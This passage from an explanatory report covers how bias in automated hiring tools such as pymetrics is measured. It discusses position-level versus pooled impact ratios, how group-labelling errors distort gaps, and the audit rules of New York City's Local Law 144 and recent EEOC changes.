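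|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Pooling all the positions shows no violation, as pymetrics had reported in its own analysis. When the positions are analyzed separately, about one in ten had an adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the algorithms had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of their applications. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 29,320.

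The percentages of positions are corrected for testing many positions, and without that correction the figure for Black applicants is 17.6%. But the researchers picked the most selected group after seeing each position's results, which makes chance differences look somewhat more significant than they are.

Pooling positions can hide adverse impact or make it appear where no position has any. Suppose one position has recommendation rates of 60% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, another has the reverse, and each position gets the same number of applicants from each group. The pooled ratio is 1, although the first position has an adverse impact on Black applicants and the second on white applicants. Now suppose the recommendation rate for both groups is 80% at one position and 40% at another. If three-quarters of white applicants but only a quarter of Black applicants apply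 to the first, the pooled rates are 70% and 50%. The ratio is 0.71, although the two groups had equal rates at each position.

Bommasani and colleagues measured only selection and had no independent measure of applicants' quality or the scores' accuracy, so the gaps could reflect biased scores or real differences in suitability. Pymetrics trains each model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database. A high score therefore means someone plays the games like the current staff, which may not mean they would do the job well.

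An outcome test would compare the later job performance of Black and white applicants who scored just above 0.5. Its result could differ from that of the four-fifths rule, because accurate scores can produce unequal selection rates, and selection rates can be equal even when one group is held to a higher standard. An auditor with outcome data could also run Gaebler and Goel's combined test.

Employers' choices after the screening could distort that comparison, and people who scored below 0.5 would have no outcomes. To solve this, Bana told HR Dive, employers could let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. To complete the test, the employer would have to hire some of them regardless of their score, which is expensive.

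Neither kind of test addresses the study's other main finding, that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were recommended for none, a higher share than if the decisions were independent. Pymetrics reuses each person's game results for up to 330 days, so someone with an unlucky result can fail repeatedly even if every group does equally well on average.

### When the group labels are wrong

Every test that compares real people requires data on which group each person belongs to. Matched-profile audits avoid this requirement because the researchers choose each profile's gender.

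Behzad and colleagues compared their automatic gender and race labels with human judgments based on names and photographs. The gender labels agreed 95% of the time, but the race labels agreed only 65.5% of the time with four categories and 72% with two (white and everyone else). They found no consistent pattern in their racial comparison, but they could easily have missed one with labels this poor.

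Labeling errors that are random and equally common in both groups shrink the measured deviation from group proportions. With 5% of labels wrong, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 9. If the human judgments were correct, 28% of the race labels would be wrong, and the same gap would appear as 4.4.

Errors in labeling applicants' groups can also let an employer pass the four-fifths rule. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of applicants, and an algorithm recommends 40% of minority applicants and 60% of the others. The true impact ratio is 0.67. If the auditor mislabels 15% of each group, the measured ratio is 0.82.

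The same errors make outcome tests understate gaps between groups. If the minority is also a fifth of the people with a given score, a 10-point gap in outcomes at that score would appear as a gap of about 5.4 points.

MinSkew can move in the opposite direction because it counts any random imbalance as a shortage. Suppose a list has exactly proportional shares, with 7 women in the first 25 places. Mislabelling 5% of candidates at random would give it an average MinSkew@25 of about −0.09. Label errors may therefore explain part of the difference between LinkedIn's figures and the outside estimates.

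Errors related to rank are worse because they can make a gap appear where none exists. If a name database mistakes many women with uncommon names for men, and those women tend to rank near the top, women will seem to be missing from the first page. An outcome test has a similar weakness if the mislabelled women do unusually well or badly.

Asking people for their race avoids guessing it but leaves some data missing. About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect to undercount the people and positions affected. The percentages could be too high or too low, depending on who chose to answer.

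### What hiring rules require

New York City has the most specific rule, Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

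If the tool selects people, the auditor uses selection rates, as in the four-fifths rule. If it produces scores, the auditor uses each group's scoring rate. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) quotes the definition of this as the rate at which the group's members score above the sample's median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail the audit, although a poor result could help someone suing under other laws. The law also doesn't require data on how the selected people performed.

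The median is a poor summary of a ranked list. Suppose 50 men and 50 women are ranked in alternating blocks of 25, with men first. Half of each group is above the median, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But a recruiter who reads only the first 25 profiles sees no women.

Small groups are another problem, because a single selection can change the impact ratio substantially. In an example in the city's rules, published online by American Legal Publishing, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American candidates, for an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The example also leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown.

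Vendors can pool data from several employers for these audits. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance doesn't distinguish pooled ratios from ratios for each position, so an audit may miss the adverse impacts that the researchers found. Employers also have some discretion to decide whether the law covers their tools.

The state comptroller's December 2025 audit called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive approach at the responsible city agency, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff.

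Illinois, by contrast, has required employers since January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has barred them from using it in ways that discriminate, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

Federal agencies are moving away from impact ratios. The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also let an employer justify a test with an adverse impact by showing that it relates to the job. Under the guidelines, a test may be unfair if one group scores lower without doing correspondingly worse in the job, which is close to Cleary's rule for aptitude tests.

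The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that the agency had not yet issued a final rule but projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The change wouldn't bind other agencies or repeal Title VII, under which people can still challenge practices with unjustified unequal effects.

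In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex. New York City's audits use the categories from one of these reports, the EEO-1. The city's law would still apply if the reports ended, but the city might have to define the categories itself.
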